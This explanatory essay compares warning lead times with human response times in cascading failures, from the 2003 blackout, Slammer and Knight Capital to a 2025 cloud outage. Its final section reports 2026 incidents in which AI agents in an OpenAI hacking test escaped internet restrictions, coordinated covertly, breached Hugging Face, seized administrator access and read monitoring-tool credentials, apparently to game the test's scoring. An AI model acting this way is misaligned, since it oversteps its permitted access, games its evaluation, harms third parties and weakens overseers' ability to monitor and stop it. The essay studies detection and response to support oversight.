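# Warning time, cascade speed and response time: can a warning help when failures outrun people?

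## When does a warning come in time?

A cascading failure, or cascade, spreads because each failing part makes others fail. When a heavily loaded power line disconnects, its current shifts to neighbouring lines, which may then overload and disconnect too. Falling prices can force indebted investors to sell, which pushes prices down further. Cascades also occur in computer networks, banks and ecosystems, and have recently become a concern with AI agents, which are AI systems that act through tools or other software with little step-by-step supervision. People who manage these systems rely on warnings ranging from control-room alarms to indicators of financial stress. But a warning prevents harm only if a response can take effect before the failure can no longer be stopped, and some cascades finish before a person could read the alarm.

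Definitions of a cascade differ somewhat between fields. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability standards for power grids, defines it as an "uncontrolled successive loss of System Elements" after an incident at any location. ps-wiki's *Cascading* gives the full definition, which adds that the resulting outage is widespread and cannot be kept within an area that studies have marked out beforehand. Fraunhofer's *Cascading Failure*, a collection of definitions, reports a narrower one from the European project CIPRNet, in which a disruption in one infrastructure makes a component fail in a second and so disrupts that too. In what follows, a cascade is any failure that spreads from part to part, including one that somebody stops early, because a warning may have worked in those cases and the grid definition excludes them.

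Every cascade has a trigger, the event that starts it. Whether an event can start a cascade depends on the system's fragility. A system is fragile when an ordinary shock is enough. A power grid with plenty of spare capacity can lose a line and carry on, but the same loss may black out a region if all the grid's lines are running near their limits. That second grid was already fragile before it lost the line. Because fragility can build over months while a trigger arrives in an instant, a warning about fragility can come much earlier than a warning about a trigger.

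### The condition

Up to some moment a response can still prevent most of the harm, and after it no response can. The point of no return is the last moment at which a response taking effect would still do so. Three durations then matter:

- Lead time (L) runs from the warning to the point of no return.
- Response latency (R) runs from the warning until the response takes effect.
- Cascade duration (C) runs from the trigger to the end of the spread.

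A warning comes in time if R < L.

That condition leaves out C, the whole length of the cascade, because the point of no return may come well before the cascade ends. A response that arrives after that point but before the end is too late for most of what it was meant to save.

Detection also takes time. Let D be the time from the trigger until a detector gives its warning, and N the time from the trigger to the point of no return. The lead time is then L = N − D, and the condition becomes D + R < N. Saving a second in detection therefore helps as much as saving a second in the response.

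Nuclear safety analysts use a formal version of this test. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, from 2022, sets out a method for estimating how likely operators are to fail at a needed action. The analyst works out how long after the event, such as a reactor trip, the action becomes "no longer beneficial", for instance because the core is already damaged. The analyst then subtracts the delay before the plant produces a cue and the operators acknowledge it. The result is the time available, which is the same as L except that the NRC starts counting when operators acknowledge the cue, whereas L starts when the warning goes out. If an alarm rings for three minutes before anyone acknowledges it, L and R are both three minutes longer than the NRC's equivalents, and the margin between them is the same.

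### What goes into response latency

R consists of interpretation, decision, execution and the delay before the action takes effect. In a control room, interpretation means noticing the alarm, checking it against other instruments and working out what is wrong. The NRC list of things that take time at this stage includes sorting out conflicting readings and waiting for a trend to appear. Decision can be quick if a procedure covers the case, but slow if several people have to agree or the person with authority is somewhere else. Execution includes travelling to the equipment, collecting tools and putting on protective gear before operating it.

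The last part of R is the easiest to forget. The NRC tells analysts to count all the time until the plant reaches the condition that matters. For example, a crew may have to cool a reactor and bring its pressure down. The operators can start the cooldown fairly soon, but finishing it typically takes much longer, depending on how fast the rules allow the reactor to cool and how many pumps and valves are working. A drill that stops timing when somebody presses the button will therefore underestimate R.

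Automation shortens the list by letting people do some of the steps in advance. A circuit breaker, in the broad sense that covers stock exchanges as well as wiring, is an automatic rule that halts or slows activity when a measurement passes a set limit. It is one kind of pre-authorised response, an action that people approve in advance and a machine carries out when set conditions occur. People still interpret and decide, but they do it weeks or years ahead, when they choose the limit and the action. R then includes only the time needed to compare the measurement with the limit, carry out the action and wait for it to take effect.

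Neither L nor R is really a single number. Crews differ and so do plant conditions, so the NRC treats both times as probability distributions and calculates the chance that the time required exceeds the time available:

P(required > available) = ∫₀^∞ [1 − F(t)] · f(t) dt

Here f(t) is the probability density of the available time, and F(t) is the probability that the crew finishes within time t. For each possible available time, the formula multiplies the chance that the crew needs longer by how likely that time is, then adds up the results. The NRC recommends a lognormal distribution, which has a long right-hand tail, for the time required, because most crews' times cluster around a middle value while a few are far longer.

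It is not enough for the usual R to be smaller than the usual L, because slower crews can still miss the window. In an illustration from the NRC, half of the crews get a portable generator running within 30 minutes and 95 percent do so within 40. If the window is exactly 35 minutes, the typical crew has five minutes to spare, but a lognormal curve through the 30- and 40-minute points puts about 19 percent of crews over the limit. If the window is itself uncertain, with a median of 35 minutes and the same relative spread, about 27 percent miss it.

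Estimating these distributions relies partly on judgment, even for nuclear plants, where crews rehearse on simulators and engineers can model the physics. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes a workshop where four NRC specialists and two from industry shared their experience of estimating the two times, along with the limitations and cautions they had met. They were not asked for numbers. Systems with less operating history presumably provide less evidence for such estimates.

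A crew can also fail by acting in time but doing the wrong thing. The NRC estimates the probability of such a mistake separately and combines it with the probability of being late. If a crew has a 5 percent chance of a mistake and a 19 percent chance of being late, it fails about 23 percent of the time.

### A cascade of half a second

In an invented network of machines, a fault in one machine spreads to all the others in 500 milliseconds (ms), so C is 500 ms. The point of no return comes at 200 ms, when so many machines are failing that nothing can save most of the others. A detector fires 20 ms after the trigger, so L is 180 ms. An automatic stop with an R of 50 ms takes effect at 70 ms, which is 130 ms before the point of no return.

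The same warning is useless to an operator who needs ten minutes (600,000 ms), more than three thousand times the lead time. Better detection would not help, because even a detector that fired at the instant of the trigger would raise L only to 200 ms. This gap is invented for the example, but measured cascade and response times can also be very far apart.

With a slower detector that fires at 160 ms, L falls to 40 ms and the same automatic stop takes effect 10 ms too late. A stop that needed 300 ms would fail with either detector, even though it is comfortably faster than the whole cascade.

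Suppose, finally, that another alarm went off three weeks before the trigger, and that this one measures fragility. It shows that the network has lost its spare capacity and that an ordinary fault could now bring all of it down. Three weeks is about three thousand times as long as the operator needs, but the alarm does not show when the trigger will come. It might be an hour away or a year away, or it might never come, and the operator can know that the interval was three weeks only after the trigger has occurred. The operator therefore cannot wait and shut the network down just before the fault.

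| Warning | L | Response | R | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector at 20 ms | 180 ms | Automatic stop | 50 ms | Yes, by 130 ms |
| Detector at 20 ms | 180 ms | Operator | 10 minutes | No |
| Detector at 160 ms | 40 ms | Automatic stop | 50 ms | No, by 10 ms |
| Fragility alarm three weeks before the trigger | About three weeks, known only afterwards | Operator | 10 minutes | Yes, for steps that need no date |

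### A valley that grows shallower

An alarm can detect that a system is fragile without showing when it will fail. We can see why by picturing the system's present state as a ball resting at the bottom of a valley. A small knock pushes the ball up the slope, and it rolls back. The time it takes to settle is the system's recovery time. In a clear lake, the knock might be a storm that stirs up the mud, and recovery is the water clearing again.

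A slow change in some background condition, such as fertiliser washing into the lake year after year, can make the valley shallower. The ball may sit almost where it always sat, so the lake still looks clear. But the slopes are gentler, so the ball rolls back more slowly, and a weaker knock will carry it over the ridge into the next valley, where the water is green with algae. If the change continues, the valley eventually flattens out and the ball rolls away with almost no knock. The tipping threshold is the level of the slowly changing condition at which this happens, and beyond it the system's present stable state no longer exists. Some systems take longer to recover as they approach such a threshold, which is called critical slowing down.

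In this picture, the shallowness of the valley represents the system's fragility and the knock represents the trigger. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013), a review of sudden shifts in ecosystems, explains that as the environment deteriorates, a disturbance becomes more likely to push the system over. Measuring the valley can therefore raise or lower the estimated odds of a collapse, but it gives no information about when the next knock will come. As an extreme case, the review mentions other researchers' suggestion that changes in climate had already put ecosystems under near-critical stress when the Chicxulub meteor struck and a mass extinction followed. Slowing recovery might in principle have revealed this stress, but not that a meteor was coming.

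The picture does not fit every case. A large enough shock can throw the ball out of a deep valley with no detectable slowing beforehand. Boettiger and colleagues also collect models in which a system crosses a real threshold without first slowing. It would be rash to assume that a stock market or a software network has such a valley until somebody has shown it.

### Before the trigger, during the cascade and after it

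A fragility alarm is most useful for work that can be done before any trigger. The operator of the invented network could reduce the load on the machines, restore the spare capacity, postpone risky maintenance, or check that the automatic stop is switched on and set correctly. None of this requires knowing when a trigger will come, though whether it is worth doing depends partly on how often no failure follows such an alarm. Boettiger and colleagues reach a similar position on shifts caused by chance events. These shifts may be impossible to predict, but managers can still make them less likely in the long run, or prepare so that the outcome is bearable if one happens.

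Once the cascade is running, the useful warning comes from a detector monitoring the cascade itself, and that warning always has a date. Whether it helps depends only on who or what can act within L. Ecosystem managers have the same problem over longer periods. Boettiger and colleagues write that recognising a shift while it is under way may be enough to avoid it, depending on how fast the system moves and how fast people can respond. Where measures take a long time to put in place relative to how fast damage occurs, people may need a prediction in advance to adapt to the shift or soften it. The fragility alarm can also help by prompting people to install the fast response that the cascade will later require.

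After the point of no return, a warning can still help with containment and recovery. Containment means keeping the harm from reaching systems that have not yet failed, each of which has its own point of no return. Suppose the half-second cascade cuts the power to a telephone network with four hours of battery. The detector's warning comes far too late for any operator to save the machines, but for the telephone network it has an L of about four hours. An operator with an R of ten minutes has ample time to bring in a generator, if one is close by. However, a delay on one task can leave less time for the next, as the NRC points out about accidents that call for several actions in a row.

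Recovery has no point of no return in the same sense, but every hour of outage adds to the harm, and a warning can help recovery start sooner. A fragility alarm gives people time to test backups and stock spare parts, and the detector can show the repair crew where the fault began. How much this helps depends on the system. Some systems return to normal once the old conditions are restored. Others settle into a second stable state and stay there even when the conditions from just before the collapse are restored, so operators have to move conditions back well past the point where the trouble started.

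## How far apart are cascade times and human response times?

The half-second cascade and ten-minute operator response are invented, but investigators have timed some real failures closely enough to make the same comparison, including a blackout, a computer worm, a faulty trading program and a cloud outage. All four have detailed records because they ended badly. A failure caught in the first few minutes rarely gets a public inquiry, so these cases show how slow people can be rather than their typical response time. For each one, it helps to ask whether noticing the problem, understanding it, getting the authority to act, or acting took longest.

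### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Ontario lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the afternoon's events, often to the second.

The trouble started in northern Ohio, where a utility called FirstEnergy ran the grid. At 14:14 its control room lost the software that sounds an alarm when equipment fails. The operators did not know this, and took the silence to mean all was well. Over the next 40 minutes, FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic pages as two servers failed. They restarted one at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem. The alarms were still not working, but the staff did not ask the control room about them.

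At 15:05:41 a high-voltage line called Harding-Chamberlin touched an overgrown tree and disconnected, although it was carrying only 44 percent of its rated load. Its current shifted to the remaining lines, two of which hit trees at 15:32 and 15:41. Smaller lines began to overload and fail. At 16:05:57 the overloaded Sammis-Star line disconnected, which the Task Force identifies as the last point at which anyone could have averted the wider cascade. Lines kept failing one by one for a few minutes. Then, between 16:10:36 and 16:13, thousands of events on the grid blacked out much of the region.

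If Harding-Chamberlin counts as the trigger, the cascade lasted about 67 minutes and could no longer be stopped after the first 60. The Task Force starts counting at Sammis-Star, which gives a seven-minute cascade that no human could have stopped. Someone who hears only the seven-minute figure will wrongly think that people never had a chance, because it leaves out the hour they had to act.

The investigators' modelling suggests that the operators could have used that hour to avert the blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57. That was about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load at three o'clock. It also suggests that a cut of at most 1,000 megawatts before 15:41 would have kept Sammis-Star in service.

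Warnings reached the control room by telephone. American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility, called at 14:32 about a brief fault on a line the two companies shared, and called again at 15:19. FirstEnergy's operator replied that there had been no alarms, so there was no problem. Staff at a nuclear plant called three times about voltage swings. An operator did not tell the computer staff that "nothing seems to be updating on the computers" until 15:42. At about 15:45 the shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system. By then, forty minutes had passed since the first line failed and about twenty remained.

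Industry rules gave dispatchers both the power and the duty to cut customers off in an emergency, so authority was not the obstacle. The operators spent most of the time trying to understand the situation, because they had to work out that their own instruments had failed before they could trust anyone else's. Disconnecting customers might have been slow too, since FirstEnergy had few breakers it could operate remotely for this purpose and no automatic scheme. It never tried to disconnect customers by hand, so nobody knows whether twenty minutes would have been enough.

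People outside FirstEnergy understood part of the problem sooner, but their remedy took longer to work. At 15:35 AEP asked PJM, which coordinated its part of the grid, to cut scheduled power trades to relieve an overloaded line. Such cuts usually take effect 30 to 60 minutes after the order, so this one would have taken effect at 16:05 at the earliest. The line failed at 15:41, while AEP and PJM were still discussing the cut, and investigators later found that even the full cut would have made little difference to the overload. After the Harding-Chamberlin line failed at 15:05, software at FirstEnergy's own coordinator, the Midwest ISO, could have shown that losing one more line would dangerously overload another. But an analyst had switched off the software's automatic runs to fix a fault and forgotten to switch them back on before going to lunch. Further data problems kept the software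 from working normally until 16:04.

Engineers' earlier choices also sped up the cascade in its final minutes. A protective relay is an automatic device that disconnects a line when the current and voltage look like a short circuit. On Sammis-Star and thirteen other important lines, relays set with a long reach reacted to heavy load as if it were a distant short circuit. Without those settings, the Task Force estimates, each line might have carried on for as long as 20 or 30 minutes before sagging into something below it. One line did last 20 minutes at well over one and a half times its normal rating. The extra time might have let operators see what was happening and shed load, so different relay settings could have delayed the point of no return.

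### The Slammer worm

The Slammer worm spread so fast that nobody had an hour to stop it. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. Slammer, also called Sapphire, used a flaw in Microsoft's database software. It began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, about half past midnight in New York. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, worked out its speed from the traffic that reached networks they were monitoring. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. After about three minutes, the worm was probing 55 million addresses a second. Within ten minutes it had infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines, and in total it infected at least 75,000.

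The worm spread fast because a single 404-byte packet was enough to infect a machine. An infected computer could send out copies as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. Code Red, a worm from 2001, had to open a connection to each target and wait for an answer, and the number of machines it had infected doubled every 37 minutes.

The cost of a delay depends on that doubling time. While growth is still exponential, a delay multiplies the number of infections by

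2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

If the response is delayed by a minute, Slammer's infections grow about 130-fold, whereas Code Red's grow about threefold in an hour's delay. At its initial rate, Slammer would have spread from one machine to 75,000 in a little over two minutes. The actual spread took longer, partly because the worm's copies clogged the networks they travelled on.

People reacted quickly by ordinary standards, and many sites were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour. The journal article *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) concludes that this filtering did nothing to limit the spread, because even the earliest of it began long after the worm had infected almost every susceptible machine. The filtering did reduce congestion, which had caused most of the disruption, including failures of cash machines and of an emergency call centre's terminals.

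Neither article splits the hour into stages. Blocking the worm was probably the easy part, since its packets were easy to recognise and arrived through a port, or numbered channel, that hardly any essential traffic used. If Slammer had come through the port for ordinary web pages, blocking that port could have done more damage than the worm. But even if administrators could have got permission and set up a filter instantly, they would have had to notice and understand the attack within a few minutes. Moore and colleagues see "no conceivable way" for administrators to respond at that speed. People did the useful work months earlier. A researcher found the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft released a patch before the flaw became public.

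### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American brokerage Knight Capital spent about 45 minutes trying to stop its own trading program. This barely counts as a cascade, because the fault spread from one server to others only when staff tried to repair it. But it is a rare measurement of how long people can take to stop a machine they own and could have disconnected. The facts here come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013), but neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

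Knight had updated its order router, a program that broke customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and had not retested the function. When the market opened, the server began sending out small orders and did not stop when the customers' orders were complete. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at an average of nearly 1,500 a second. Knight lost more than $460 million on the resulting positions.

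Knight's systems began e-mailing a warning to a group of staff at about 8:01, before the market opened at 9:30. The 97 e-mails named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". L was therefore about 89 minutes even if the point of no return came at the opening bell. But nobody had designed the e-mails as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and the response never began.

Senior staff noticed almost immediately that large positions were building up in one account as the market opened. Knight had given that account a limit of $2 million, but the monitoring screen did not display limits, produced no automatic alerts and was not connected to anything that could block orders. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where these had come from. They searched for the cause while the router kept trading. One attempted repair removed the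 new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and new orders then set off Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight seems to have spent most of the 45 minutes trying to understand the problem, although the SEC does not time the separate attempts. Much of that understanding was unnecessary for stopping the losses, because staff could have disconnected the router without knowing what Power Peg was. But Knight had no procedure for such incidents and no clear guidance on when technology staff should take a malfunctioning system off the market, so they looked for a diagnosis before deciding to stop. One trading group had automatic shutdowns that stopped some of its strategies when losses passed a limit, but the router had nothing similar.

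### The Google Cloud outage of June 2025

Google Cloud, which rents computing to other organisations, had an outage on 12 June 2025. Engineers understood the fault within minutes, then spent most of the response carrying out the fix. The fault was in Service Control, a system that checks requests against quotas and other policies.

Google added a new check to Service Control on 29 May, releasing the code region by region so that any fault would show up in one place first. But the faulty code never ran during that rollout, because only a particular policy change would trigger it. Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Arent Enough*, calls this the most embarrassing admission in Google's incident report. The faulty code then went unused for two weeks.

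The policy change made at about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June contained blank fields that the new code could not handle. thenote.app's *Google Cloud Service Health Updates* (2025), a repost of Google's preliminary account, attributes the failure to an invalid automated quota update. According to the full report, as quoted on Willison's blog (2025), Google's systems replicated the change worldwide within seconds, and Service Control began crashing repeatedly in every region. Google had introduced the code in stages but let the data reach every region at once. Each region failed because it received the same data, not because another region had failed. The failure then spread to products that relied on Service Control, and they began rejecting customers' requests.

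Engineers identified the root cause within 10 minutes, according to Cyber Security News, which cites Google's report. They already had a "red button", a built-in switch to turn off the new check. According to BTW Media's *One policy every region*, the switch was ready to send out after about 25 minutes and had reached every region after about 40. Noticing and understanding the problem took at most a quarter of that time, and execution took most of the rest. Engineers had to distribute the switch through the same impaired systems it was meant to restore, BTW Media explains. The new code also had no feature flag, a setting that lets engineers turn code on gradually and turn it off if it causes problems. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) describes having a red button without a feature flag as puzzling, since in its author's experience red buttons usually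 rely on such flags.

Most regions recovered within two hours. In us-central1, the largest, the fix started a second overload when many Service Control tasks restarted together and all sent requests to the same database. The tasks lacked the randomised delays that would have spread the requests out. Google had to slow the restarts and move some of the load elsewhere, and the region stayed impaired for up to 2 hours 40 minutes.

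Published figures for the length of the outage differ because they use different end points. Google's preliminary account gives three hours, from 10:49 to 13:49, with after-effects of up to an hour for some products and longer for a few. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), a page compiled from status notices, gives 7 hours 27 minutes, measured until Google marked the incident as resolved.

Google's public notice came about an hour after the policy change, so customers at first had to notice and diagnose the failure themselves. GitLab, a software company, logged the notice in its *Incident Review* at 18:49, apparently in UTC (11:49 Pacific time). GitLab's services began to recover six minutes later. A customer who had waited for the notice before switching to a backup would have gained very little.

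No response that began after 10:45 could have kept the fault out of other regions. The forty-minute response still prevented many failed requests, because more were failing every minute. The 2003 blackout was harder to reverse, and some areas waited four days for power.

### Milliseconds, minutes and hours

The claim that cascades happen in milliseconds is often true of single steps. A relay can disconnect a line in less than a tenth of a second, and on the afternoon of the blackout two lines in Michigan went out a tenth of a second apart. Knight's router averaged a trade every 0.7 milliseconds. The fastest Slammer-infected machine that Moore and colleagues observed sent 26,000 probes a second.

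Whole cascades took much longer. Google's faulty policy reached every region in seconds, Slammer infected most of its targets in about ten minutes, and the blackout ran for over an hour. The extra time comes from the gaps between steps. Each new Slammer infection took tens of thousands of probes, because nearly all of them reached addresses with no vulnerable machine. In Ohio, 26 minutes passed between the failure of the first big line and the second. Those gaps give people time to respond, but they can shrink abruptly. The blackout's lines failed minutes apart for most of an hour, and then the grid collapsed in less than three minutes.

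Human response times varied less in these four cases. Google's engineers needed about 40 minutes to put their fix in place, Knight's staff needed about 45 to stop the orders, and many network administrators had filters running within an hour. FirstEnergy's operators took about 40 minutes just to recognise that they were in trouble. Four failures are too few to establish a typical figure, and a crew rehearsing a familiar emergency may respond much faster. But even with a correct diagnosis within ten minutes and a switch built for the purpose, Google's engineers responded far more slowly than the fault spread.

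The times below run from the trigger.

| Case | Trigger | Cascade duration | First human action | Effective human action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout, August 2003 | A high-voltage line touches a tree | About 67 minutes, with the point of no return at 60 | About 30 minutes: AEP asks for relief on an overloaded line | None before the cascade ended |
| Slammer, January 2003 | Release of the worm | About 10 minutes to infect over 90 percent of vulnerable machines | Many sites filter traffic within an hour | None against the spread; the filters eased congestion |
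| Knight Capital, August 2012 | Customer orders set off old code at the market's opening | About 45 minutes, until staff stopped the orders | Staff see the positions at the opening; their first repair attempt has no published time | About 45 minutes: the orders stop |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | A policy change with blank fields | Seconds to reach every region | Diagnosis within 10 minutes | About 40 minutes for the fix; up to 2 hours 40 minutes for the largest region to recover |

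## How fast did the AI agent incidents of 2026 unfold, and when were they noticed?

The AI agent incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 were far slower than Slammer or Knight's router. The best-documented attack lasted days, and some incidents came to light only weeks or months afterwards. Four dates help show where the time went: when the agents acted (occurrence), when somebody noticed (detection), when somebody worked out whose agents they were (attribution), and when the public or the affected party heard about it (disclosure). Attribution matters for stopping an agent as well as for assigning blame, because victims can lock an agent out of their own systems, but usually only its operator can switch it off.

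### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The most fully documented incident is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 the AI developer OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can break into software. The agents taking the test were supposed to work separately and without internet access. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

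According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, which gives times in UTC, agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July. On the morning of 10 July, they found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. They first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, and first ran their own commands on a company server at 16:07 that day. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access across several groups of the company's servers. They copied source code at 00:50 on 13 July. Hugging Face's security team cut off their access later that day, about two and a half days after they first extracted data.

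Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before it ended, but the published accounts differ on when. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week", which would mean Monday 13 July at the earliest. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on Saturday 11 July.

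Some of Hugging Face's security tools had raised alerts. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarises the company's later report, says that the alerts' priority stayed too low and that nobody connected them while the attack was running. Hugging Face's first statement credits an AI-assisted system with flagging the intrusion by connecting such signals. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the connection came near the end of the attack. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend cover had been a weakness.

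When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. It had used an AI model to analyse its logs in hours rather than the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused to handle the attack material, so it had to run a freely downloadable model on its own machines.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. It also reported that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. The companies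 identified the attacker only when they shared these findings, nine days after the first data leaked. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble before July. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and breaking the rules on internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using a shared internal service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

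A week later the agents' activity overloaded that shared service and took it down. Responders investigated on 5 July and found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, rebuilt it and closed the weaknesses they had found. But the leaders of incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board at the time, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet within about a day.

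The 27 June alert came two weeks before the first Hugging Face data leaked, so L was about two weeks if that leak counts as the point of no return. Stopping the run that the alert concerned would not necessarily have prevented the attack, which came from runs that OpenAI started after 7 July. The alert could have helped if OpenAI had responded by suspending such tests until the agents could no longer reach each other or the internet. Somebody with authority would have had to decide this, and two weeks was plenty of time to do so.

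The next important alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. The agents did a great deal in that time:

- At 14:43 they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool.
- At 15:59 they took full control of an underlying machine.
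- At 16:48 they created an administrator account.

In this case, the agents acted faster than the people responding to them, even after a warning. But the first of the three events came 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, so a response that took effect within two hours would have come before all three.

OpenAI has since set a faster schedule. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging concerning activity. For severe alerts, the on-call teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If everything goes to plan, R is about an hour plus the time needed to carry out the pause. That would have left more than an hour to spare in the events of 19 July.

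OpenAI also believes that its present monitoring, which examines the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate in hindsight, and a page does little if the person who receives it lets the run continue, as happened in June. No outside investigator has checked OpenAI's account of its response. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to leave its investigation process out of their study, so the detection and response times come from the company's own report.

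### Other incidents of 2026

AI agents' access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, took much longer to come to light. The agents accessed the portal on 18 June, OpenAI knew about it in August, and the Australian government was not told until 10 September. If OpenAI first found out in August, it took six to eleven weeks to notice, and another ten days to six weeks passed before the government was told. Difficulty in detecting the agents cannot explain the second delay, because OpenAI already knew about the access.

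In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both reported that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Anthropic breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, and Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest breach therefore became public three to four months after it happened. Those dates do not show how long Anthropic took to notice the breaches or how long it then spent investigating them.

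An incident at OpenAI on 20 September may have gone better. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes an agent in a training run that contacted an outside chatbot despite restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped the affected run and had reported the incident by 25 September, so detection, attribution and disclosure together took at most five days. Attribution would have been easy, since the agent was in OpenAI's own training run. Expanded monitoring after the July attack may also have helped, but one case is not enough to establish that. The dates also don't show whether OpenAI noticed the incident within minutes or days.

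| Incident | Occurrence | Detection | Attribution | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11–13 July | 11–13 July by Hugging Face; 19 July by OpenAI, through later activity on its own systems | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | Known to OpenAI in August | Known to OpenAI in August | 10 September, to the Australian government |
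| Anthropic evaluations | From April | By 30 July | By 30 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September | By 25 September |

### Did people have time?

These dates suggest that the delay lay in noticing and attributing the activity, and that the agents were never too fast for people. The Hugging Face case mostly supports this. Just over eight days passed between the first data leak and the alert on 19 July that led OpenAI to its agents. OpenAI began stopping the runs within hours of the alert, and took about another day to connect the agents to Hugging Face.

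But the June alert doesn't fit the inference so well, because OpenAI's staff noticed and identified the agents but misjudged how serious their behaviour was. Better detection would have given staff the same information sooner, and they might still have made the same decision. The Medicare case also includes a delay after OpenAI knew.

How much time people had also depends on what they were trying to protect. Agents posted the first stolen Hugging Face production credentials to their message board 26 minutes after the first data leaked. Few security teams could count on waking someone on a Saturday morning and blocking an attacker in that time. The source code was safe for another 44 hours. A response that took a day would have been far too late to protect the first credentials, but it would still have protected the source code if it had completely removed the agents' access.

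Agents can also attack faster than this. In *AI agent at the wheel*, Clark describes an intrusion observed by the security company Sysdig. A human attacker used an AI agent to break in and copy an internal database within an hour. A team as fast as Google's engineers, who took 40 minutes to make their fix, would have had to notice the attack almost immediately to stop it within the hour. People had time to act in the 2026 incidents with detailed timelines, but some of the harm came within minutes or a few hours, and an organisation that takes a day to respond will be too late to prevent it.

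### Agent speed and software speed

Hugging Face's record of the attack gives a rough measure of how quickly agents act. The company recovered about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, according to a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). That averages one action every 22 seconds, counting all the agents together. The pace varied a good deal, with noze giving 1,135 actions for 10 July, when the agents were mostly looking for a way in, and 7,677 for 11 July, when they found one. On 11 July, the busiest day, they averaged an action every 11 seconds.

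At the rate it traded, Knight's router would have matched the agents' volume of activity on their busiest day in about five seconds, and over the whole four and a half days in about twelve.

The comparison is loose, because an action might be a single command or the start of a long script, and Hugging Face could not recover everything. Dividing the total by the number of agents would not give one agent's speed, since many of them were also working on other projects. Still, there is a clear reason for a large gap. These agents run on language models, which are AI systems that generate text. An agent typically writes out some reasoning and a command, then waits for the result and reads it before acting again. This usually takes seconds but can take minutes. A trading router applies fixed rules and doesn't need to pause like this.

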